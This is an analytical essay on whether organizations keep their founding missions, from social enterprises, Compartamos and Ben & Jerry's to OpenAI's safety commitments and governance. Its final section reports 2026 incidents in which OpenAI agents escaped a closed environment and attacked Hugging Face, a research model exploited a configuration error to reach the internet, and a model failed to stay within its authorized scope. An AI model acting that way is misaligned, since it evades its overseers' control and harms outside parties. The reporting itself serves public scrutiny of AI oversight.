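A sincere founding mission doesn't guarantee good results, as an invented example shows. Suppose an ordinary workshop finds regular jobs for 50 of its 100 trainees. A similar workshop whose founders cared more about the mission gives its trainees more attention, which adds 8 placements. The extra attention also lowers productivity by 10 percent, which leaves less money for training. If each percent of lost productivity means half a placement fewer, the second workshop places 53 trainees. It would place only 48, fewer than the ordinary workshop, if each percent meant a whole placement fewer.

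The French results are more relevant to founding missions than anything in the Stanford study of employment blueprints, because they concern whom the organization was meant to help. But they don't establish that the founders' emphasis on the social mission caused the lower productivity. Founders who care most about the mission may hire people with the most serious difficulties, and a workshop with such a staff would produce less under any management. Five years of data help only a little, because a founding team's emphasis is fixed and researchers can't observe the same enterprise with and without it.

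Battilana and colleagues also compared individual enterprises to see how some limited the damage. One effective approach was to assign social and commercial work to separate groups and create "spaces of negotiation", where the groups could discuss the trade-offs between them. For example, a production manager may need an experienced trainee for a rush order on the same day a social worker has arranged a job interview for him. If the manager and social worker meet every week, they can settle this openly. Without such meetings, whoever has more authority will probably win each time, and the mission may drift even though no one argued that it should.

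In a later essay, Battilana observed that organizations that sustained both social and commercial goals seemed to share a culture that balanced the two. This is plausible, but organizations that failed to sustain both may have had such a culture too.

### Lending to the poor

The best-known accusation of mission drift is against Compartamos, a Mexican microfinance lender, which makes very small loans to poor people. It began in 1990 as a nonprofit program, became a for-profit company in 2000 and later obtained a banking license. In April 2007 its shareholders, some of them nonprofits, sold about 30 percent of the shares to the public for more than $400 million. Its borrowers, mostly women, were paying close to 100 percent interest a year, including tax. Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, said that such lenders had become the moneylenders they were meant to replace.

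The listing made these profits famous, but it can't have caused the interest rates that Compartamos was already charging. The bank's defenders argued that the profits had paid for its growth, which let it reach far more poor women than donations would have. Compartamos was still giving poor people access to credit through small loans, so it had drifted from its mission only if that mission had ever included keeping the credit cheap.

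Studies of many lenders suggest that such stories don't represent the whole industry. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) used 11 years of data on rated lenders from many countries. Its main measure was average loan size, because a lender that moves to richer customers will usually make larger loans. It found no increase across the industry, and no general shift toward customers in cities or toward loans to individuals instead of groups. However, lenders with higher average profits or higher average costs did tend to make larger loans, so the pressure to drift was real. *Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) came to a similar conclusion using data on 124 lenders in 49 countries. It found that lenders could earn profits while serving the poor, but that there was a trade-off between profitability and serving the very poorest.

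Loan size is an imperfect measure of drift. It would miss a lender that doubled its interest rate and kept its loans small, which is roughly what critics accused Compartamos of. It would also count a lender as drifting if its original customers had prospered and wanted to borrow more. And an average can stay the same while some lenders move toward richer customers and others toward poorer ones. Still, these studies are better evidence of how often drift happens than any single listing, because they include lenders that drew little public attention.

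### Advertised values and employees' opinions

Most large companies claim to have values, but the claims seem to mean little. *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found that proclaimed values were irrelevant to performance, but that firms did better when employees thought their top managers trustworthy and ethical. The 2013 working-paper version reports that in 2011, 85 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had a section on corporate culture on their websites, and 70 percent claimed integrity or something close to it. Companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than the others and faced class-action lawsuits about as often, although their customers were more satisfied.

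For a measure that is harder to fake, the researchers used surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. The surveys covered about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "Management's actions match its words" and that management was honest and ethical. People who like their job may give high marks for everything, so the researchers controlled for answers to a less closely related statement, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. With this control, companies that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity had, on average, a stock market value relative to assets about 0.19 standard deviations higher.

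In the sample of 385 listed companies and 294 private ones, integrity was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the listed companies than in similar private ones. This gap is small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical listed company would rank at about the 42nd percentile of comparable private companies, and many listed companies would score higher than most private ones.

Guiso and colleagues suggested that investors undervalue integrity in the short term, which tempts managers of listed companies to neglect it. They also noted that the head of a listed company speaks to shareholders and employees at the same time. For instance, a manager who wants to punish misconduct severely may hold back because investors could take the punishment as a sign of a wider scandal.

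The comparison doesn't show that going public caused the lower scores, because companies choose whether to go public, and those that do may already have been different. The researchers could follow only two companies through the change. The integrity score fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other. The companies in the sample had also applied for a list of the best employers, which probably kept out many of the worst ones.

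Among listed companies, those that had received venture capital scored higher on integrity than those that hadn't, and whether a founder still sat on the board made no detectable difference. Both results complicate the idea that outside investors corrupt a company while founders protect it. But listed companies with large shareholders scored lower on matching words with actions, which fits the view that strong owners can make promises harder to keep. None of these scores measures a social mission directly, since a tobacco company could score well if its managers said they would sell more cigarettes and then did.

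### From a motto to a contract

Google put its motto, "Don't be evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing. The motto had no legal force, so Google's managers could drop it whenever they liked. In 2018 they cut it from the opening of the code of conduct and left one mention at the end. Critics have accused the company of abandoning the motto, according to an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News.

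Google's conduct was less consistent than its admirers or critics suggest. It launched a censored search engine in China in 2006, then stopped censoring it in 2010 and moved the service to Hong Kong. Google risked losing a huge market, apparently for the sake of its motto, "Don't be evil," but it was giving up less than it seemed because it trailed a Chinese rival there and had just suffered a cyberattack that it traced to China. Nobody could have forced it to make the same choice in a market it dominated.

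A contract is harder to drop, because breaking it can lead to a lawsuit. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and campaigned for social causes through it. In 2000 the food and household goods multinational Unilever bought the company for $326 million (Just Food). The founders said they would have preferred to stay independent, but called the mission "a driving force behind our many successes" (Food Online, 2000), so Unilever had a commercial reason to keep it.

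The merger agreement gave an independent board of 11 directors primary responsibility for the social mission. B Lab (2011), a nonprofit that certifies companies' social standards, published the relevant clauses. Seven of the directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if most of the seven asked it to. The board could block new products, marketing and uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and had the final say on the yearly business plan.

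The agreement's weak point was enforcement. Food Online reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. But the agreement, included in Cohen (2022), *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, lists the sections that people outside the contract can enforce. The section on the board's powers over the mission is not among them. That left Ben & Jerry's to enforce the section against its owner, under a chief executive the owner had chosen. In 2011, B Lab noted a "lack of clarity" about the board's right to sue and required extra audits and disclosure to compensate.

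### When the mission became costly at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's relationship with Unilever began to break down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, Reuters). Unilever arranged to sell the brand's rights to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, so that sales could continue. Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the deal (Fortune, 2022), and the two sides settled in 2022. In a later lawsuit, the independent directors accused Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza and planned criticism of President Trump, and of ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

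In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield had resigned in protest that September. In December Magnum removed the chair of the Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, and told three other directors to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge" or face removal, according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). It also introduced nine-year term limits that counted years already served. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The acquisition agreement had restricted the owner's right to remove directors, but the new eligibility rules had much the same effect as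 removing them.

On 21 August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement did not give the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, a right to sue on the company's behalf. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) noted that disputes over payments and board governance could go ahead. Stempel reported that the directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules, so a court may still rule against Magnum on those rules.

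Days after the ruling, the company named three new directors and signaled that it meant to replace the foundation entirely, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen argued that the appointments were improper. A company spokesperson said that they followed the merger agreement and that the company remained committed to its progressive values. Cohen has also run a public campaign to "Free Ben & Jerry's" and accuses Magnum of starving the company's charitable work of money, as Fortune (2026) reported.

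Magnum blames the old board for much of the conflict. In September it filed counterclaims alleging that Mittal had appointed friends as directors and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her lawyer said Magnum was trying to intimidate her because of her advocacy for Palestinian rights. No court has settled these allegations, but they point to a risk in letting a board choose its own successors. Such a board can resist an owner who has found misconduct as well as one who wants to abandon the mission.

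Ben & Jerry's still engages in activism. Its spokesperson listed recent campaigns on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees, along with a flavor tied to an anti-authoritarian campaign, in Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). None of his examples concerned Israel or Gaza. The mission has therefore survived in the company's wording and some of its conduct, but the independent board that was supposed to guard it has lost most of its original members. Activism that attracts customers may well continue under any owner, but the dispute is over who decides when activism doesn't attract them.

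In late October 2026 the founders were exploring a deal to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give employees shares in the company, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale. By then the board had five independent members.

### What public benefit status adds

A public benefit corporation's charter states its mission, so its duty to pursue that mission doesn't depend on a contract with a buyer. This matters most in a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other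 interests against the price, though they could still have sold to him.

Under the law of Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the interests; customers, employees and the public cannot. The shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Shareholders can also remove the company's public benefit status by a majority vote if the board proposes it. The only people who can enforce the public benefit in court would therefore often profit from ignoring it.

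The few publicly traded public benefit corporations include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. Veeva went public in 2013 as a conventional company and converted in 2021, so its status is not an imprint of its founding. Its conversion shows that shareholders will sometimes accept a wider duty. It's less clear what they would do if that duty cost them a large part of their investment, since none of these companies has had a well-known conflict on the scale of the one at Ben & Jerry's.

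### Ownership by a foundation

Some founders avoid the problem of shareholders by giving control of the company to a foundation, as Ernst Abbe did at Zeiss. This is common in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Such an owner, called an industrial foundation, has no shareholders of its own. Its board runs it under a charter the founder wrote, and a public authority supervises it and must approve important changes to the charter.

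*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other owners. The foundations kept their companies for longer, and those companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive. The study is the best evidence that a legal structure can protect a company from short-term pressure, because it covers many ordinary companies as well as famous ones.

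The survival of foundation-owned companies is weaker evidence about missions. Founders probably give foundations their healthiest companies, which would have survived longer anyway. Many charters also make the company's own success the main purpose and charity a use for the dividends. Such a foundation can preserve a brewery for a century without ever asking it to give up sales. Foundations can also loosen rules that get in the way of growth. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation changed its charter so that it no longer had to own most of the brewer's capital, though it still had to hold most of the votes. This made it easier for Carlsberg to raise money for a large takeover.

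### When missions last

Missions have lasted most reliably where they were also profitable, as precision was at Zeiss and activism was for many years at Ben & Jerry's. When a mission became expensive, its survival depended more on who could enforce it than on how strongly the founders had worded it. Employees at Zeiss had a right to sue and benefits of their own to protect. At Ben & Jerry's the guardians had wide powers on paper, but the court found that they could not sue on the company's behalf, and the owner found a way to replace them. A protection is likely to hold if its enforcers would lose something when the mission goes, and if the people who would gain from the mission's removal can't choose the enforcers' replacements. The French enterprises suggest that a regular way of settling conflicts before they reach a court also helps.

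These conclusions come from a small number of cases, several of which are known because of how they ended. Historians studied Zeiss because its habits lasted, and journalists covered Compartamos and Ben & Jerry's because they seemed to betray their missions. A bakery that quietly stopped hiring former prisoners, or quietly kept hiring them at a loss for thirty years, would appear in neither group. If reporters cover 90 percent of the missions that fail and 10 percent of those that survive, an industry with a 50 percent failure rate will appear to have a 90 percent failure rate.

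The law may not have forced Ben & Jerry's directors to sell the company to Unilever. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (Page and Katz, 2012) quotes the standard account, in which they had to sell to the highest bidder against the founders' wishes, and calls it a "popular legend". The merger agreement gives some reason to doubt that account. It counted a rival bid as superior only if the bid offered shareholders more and was at least as good for the company's other stakeholders, so the directors evidently thought they could consider more than the price. If they could have refused Unilever's offer, the sale was partly a choice, and the company's later troubles are weaker evidence that the law makes it impossible to keep a mission.

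## Has OpenAI kept its founding safety mission?

OpenAI still says its purpose is to make advanced AI benefit humanity, as it announced in 2015, but it has dropped or loosened most of the commitments that would have required sacrifices for that purpose. In 2026 it also slowed its work several times for safety reasons, mostly after something had gone wrong.

### The founding documents

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement, in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set the goal of advancing AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and several other funders had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

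The founders thought it was hard to predict when AI would reach human level. They found it equally hard to imagine how much good it could do and how much damage it could cause "if built or used incorrectly." By the time AI reached that level, they wanted there to be a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. A nonprofit suited this aim because it had no shareholders to satisfy. They also planned to encourage researchers to publish their work and to share any patents with the world.

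OpenAI's founding announcement explicitly mentioned safety only once, in a wish to see AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The version on the site today (OpenAI, 2015) still carries the original date but omits "safely". The edit removed the only mention of safety from the company's own copy of the announcement, though it may have been meant only to tidy a clumsy phrase.

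Openness and safety can also conflict, because a laboratory that publishes everything gives its methods to careless people as well as careful ones. The founders did not settle which aim should take priority. OpenAI came closer to doing so in its 2018 Charter, where it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing over time.

OpenAI also made a much more specific commitment in the Charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little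 time for precautions.

The Charter contains OpenAI's clearest early promise to accept a commercial loss for safety, but OpenAI made it more than two years after its founding. The Charter counts as a founding document only if the sensitive period lasted that long. That seems reasonable for a small research laboratory with no business yet, although it means the safety mission took shape later than the commitments to openness and nonprofit status.

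The promise also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI. There is no public sign that OpenAI has judged any rival to meet these conditions, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to put safety first. A company could keep such a promise indefinitely by never deciding that a rival qualifies.

### The mission statement in the tax filings

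American charities must describe their mission in a public tax form every year, so OpenAI's filings show how it worded its mission each year. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reproduces the statements, and the table shows the main differences.

| Years covered | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Benefit humanity as a whole, without a need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
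| 2018–2019 | The same, without the sentence on sharing openly |
| 2020 | Minor rewording |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely" benefits humanity; the rest almost unchanged |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

These six versions contain five changes, one fewer than in Gioino's headline. Gioino also writes that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but it first appeared in the one for 2022. Before that, OpenAI wrote of building "safe" AI. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, likewise found that the statement did not change in 2023 and that OpenAI deleted nearly all of it in 2024.

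The last filing, which OpenAI released in November 2025, removed two commitments from the mission statement. One was the aim of building safe AI, which had been in the statement since 2016. The other was freedom from the need for financial return, which dated back to the 2015 announcement. OpenAI had already dropped openness in its filing for 2018, the year it published its Charter.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change and argued in The Conversation that it signaled that OpenAI now put profit above the safety of its products. He added that it would be hard to hold the directors accountable for safety when neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions it.

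OpenAI had already explained the new wording when it announced its restructuring, before Ebrahim wrote. According to Gioino, OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and sharing the benefits. OpenAI wrote that the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

The mission sentence in the 2024 tax filing is almost identical to the one in the 2018 Charter, which gives this explanation some support, since OpenAI did not invent the sentence to please the investors of 2025. But the Charter follows it with a list of commitments that give it some force, and the filing omits them. Ebrahim's point about accountability therefore stands even if he is wrong about the motive, because a director who approved a reckless release would find it easier to argue that it would benefit humanity than that it was safe.

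In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out its promise to step aside for a safer rival (Euronews, 2026). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that the emphasis had moved from safety and long-term risk toward economic benefits. The Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website that June. OpenAI had not withdrawn the promise, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it still applied.

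Safety returned to the company's public statements later in the year. Around the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a set threshold. The proposal did not specify who would enforce this. OpenAI argued that common standards would spare careful companies a competitive disadvantage, whereas in 2018 it had promised to accept such a disadvantage on its own.

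Judged by its wording, OpenAI has kept its general purpose but lost most of its safety mission. It often talks about safety, and did so more in late 2026 than in the spring. But its formal mission statement doesn't list anything the company must refuse to do, and the status of the one document that does list such things is uncertain.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's structure changed because its founders had underestimated the cost of their research. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form balanced raising this money with serving its mission. It therefore set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

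The cap was generous. Ebrahim wrote that Microsoft first invested $1 billion and could receive up to 100 times that amount. The cap would therefore have taken effect only after Microsoft had collected $100 billion. OpenAI nevertheless presented it as a safety measure, saying in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that limited returns would reduce the company's incentive to pursue profit without bound and risk deploying something "potentially catastrophically dangerous".

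Investors later pressed for the cap's removal. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company with uncapped profits. It made the change in October 2025. The cap was so high that removing it may have made little difference, but in that case it was never much of the safeguard OpenAI had told the public it was.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

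On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power over the company to dismiss Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Four of the six directors, including Sutskever, made the decision. The other two were Altman and Brockman. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote, as the founders of the capped-profit company had intended.

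Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Brockman resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered jobs to both men and to anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had full legal authority, but they could not run OpenAI without its employees, who could work elsewhere. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Unlike the pensions at Zeiss, the planned sale gave employees a financial reason to side with the chief executive over the nonprofit that was supposed to control him.

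However, the crisis tested the board's power more clearly than it tested the safety mission. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information, including about the company's safety processes. The directors also explained their decision so poorly at the time that employees who cared about safety had little reason to support them. A board with a documented safety dispute might have done better. Still, the failed attempt may deter later directors from dismissing the chief executive.

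### Who controls OpenAI now?

The 2025 restructuring divided OpenAI into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, the OpenAI Group. The Foundation owns about 26 percent of the Group's shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Ebrahim concluded that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control, and Gioino made a similar claim.

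The Foundation owns about 26% of the Group, but its control comes from its right to appoint every member of the Group's board. Its shares determine how much money it receives, so if the Group paid out $1 billion in dividends, the Foundation would get about $260 million. If the Group's directors wanted to release a model that the Foundation considered dangerous, the Foundation could choose different directors regardless of how many shares it held.

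The Foundation's stake gives it a reason to approve profitable releases, just as an investor has, because its wealth depends on the Group's share price. The Foundation could answer that a higher share price gives it more to spend on charity.

California's attorney general and OpenAI agreed on conditions for the restructuring, and Delaware's attorney general endorsed the agreement. As Ebrahim summarized the conditions, a safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can require measures to reduce risk, which could include halting a release. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not the Group's finances. These powers are significant, since few of the mission-driven companies discussed earlier had a body that could stop a product without the owners' consent.

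In early 2026, all but one of the directors sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group, and Ebrahim found it hard to see how they could oversee themselves. The law gives them different duties in each role, but they bring the same loyalties to both. When the Foundation's board considers whether to overrule the Group, most of its members have to review a decision they recently helped make.

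The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint one more director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, some weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked there in its early years. The critical review *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since only Christiano and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, now sit only on the Foundation's board. The other nine of the eleven directors serve on both boards, including two from banking and finance who joined in July.

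Christiano would lose any vote that split along those lines by nine to two. He may still have more influence than his vote gives him, because other directors would find it awkward to dismiss warnings from a specialist they had just appointed. His field is also the one the founders worried about, but because the agreement required such a director by October, his appointment is better evidence of the attorney general's influence than of the founders'.

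The *Report Card* also criticized the directors' private interests. Altman holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to act diligently to minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise its broader purpose. These stakes do not prove that Altman has favored any of the companies, but they give the directors another conflict to manage.

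### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024 to enforce its nonprofit mission, objecting to the creation of a for-profit business. His own record complicates his claim to be defending the nonprofit. According to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, he had proposed early in 2018 to take control of OpenAI himself, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused.

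The case depended on when Musk should have sued. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, the judge considered this a factual dispute and left it to the jury.

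On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The decision was unanimous, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict does not settle whether the company abandoned its mission.

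Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on any such appeal by early December. The appeal that IBTimes Australia described in July is part of a separate trade secrets case brought by Musk's company xAI.

Donors have a reason to watch how a nonprofit uses their money, but the outcome shows how easily enforcement by donors can fail. Companies often change their structure in small steps, and a donor who waits until the last step to sue may find that the time limit ran from the first. The state attorneys general are better placed to enforce the mission because they have an agreement with specific conditions. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation into OpenAI's conduct in 2026.

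Structurally, OpenAI has kept the nonprofit's legal control but lost much of what was meant to make that control independent. The Foundation can still choose the Group's directors and, unlike ordinary shareholders, stop a dangerous release. But the profit cap is gone, and most of the people who would have to use the Foundation's powers are also the people those powers are supposed to restrain.

### Promises to safety researchers

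OpenAI made its most measurable promise to give something up for safety in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on keeping AI systems under human control when they become much more capable than people. OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the next four years.

Computing power is scarce at an AI developer, so a fifth of it was a lot to give up. But the promise referred to what OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company was growing fast. If its computing power had increased fivefold, the promised amount would have fallen to 4 percent of the total.

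OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and never provided the promised share. OpenAI has not published figures that contradict this.

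The *Report Card* lists three more safety groups that OpenAI has since dissolved: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Closing a team does not necessarily end its work, because a company can move the researchers into product groups, where they may have more influence on what it sells. But they then report to managers who have products to finish, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much safety research remains. OpenAI's failure to supply the computing power is stronger evidence than these closures, because the company had named an amount in advance.

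OpenAI has also changed its rules for dangerous models. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It must also have safeguards in place while developing a model with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations of an internal advisory group, with oversight from the board's safety committee.

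That version also introduced a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. The argument for the clause is that one company's caution achieves little if a dangerous product is already on sale elsewhere. But several developers with such a clause could each relax their safeguards in response to the others, leaving them all with weaker protections than they started with.

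The clause does not directly contradict the Charter, which concerned a careful rival rather than a careless one. But both documents cover what OpenAI should do when a rival is ahead. In 2018 OpenAI said it would help the rival, and in 2025 it said it might lower its own standards under some conditions. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from the closed environment where the company was running them. They attacked Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. The *Report Card* states that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before.

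OpenAI then announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI described a model at this level as able to devise and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-defended targets from only a general instruction. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

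Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI went further on 18 August, pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as reasons. The delay was fairly short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). By 10 September it had unveiled a version of ChatGPT for banks that used Astra.

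OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training resumed less than a month later, on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had tightened security and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

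OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI therefore gave up several weeks of sales from an improved model, but it did not stop releasing models altogether.

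The table shows what preceded each of these decisions, along with two that concern outside oversight.

| Decision in 2026 | Month | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the development of Astra | August | Internal tests, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
| Pause some advanced training | August | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests |
| Appoint Christiano | September | A deadline in the agreement with California |
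| Pause training again | September | A model's unauthorized internet access |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Internal tests, after both incidents |
| Admit outside assessors | November | Anthropic's similar pledge and an accord with the White House |

The last decision also fell short of what Altman had promised. In September he pledged to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the choice of groups but argued that their access was narrower than Altman had pledged. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable.

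A company with no safety mission would probably also have paused after its software broke into another business, to avoid lawsuits and regulatory action and to reassure customers. OpenAI's managers could have expected investigations from the day they learned of the attack, although California's became public only in September and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents in October.

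The two decisions that followed internal tests are better evidence of a mission. OpenAI acted on what a model might do before the model had hurt anyone outside the company. It followed its existing policy, although its leaders could have rejected the advisory group's recommendation or looked for a way to use the clause about competitors. According to InfoCom, OpenAI later said that it had paused despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

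OpenAI's weak commercial position makes its restraint more impressive. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that in August Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI in revenue and OpenAI's losses were growing. Anthropic's leaders had felt ahead of their rivals when they restricted Mythos that spring, but OpenAI slowed down when it had customers to win back. Outsiders cannot tell how much the pauses cost, because OpenAI has not published an estimate and kept releasing other models during them.

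### The postponed listing

OpenAI also gave safety as its reason for not going public in 2026. It had filed confidentially in June for a possible listing. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman said in September that it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety".

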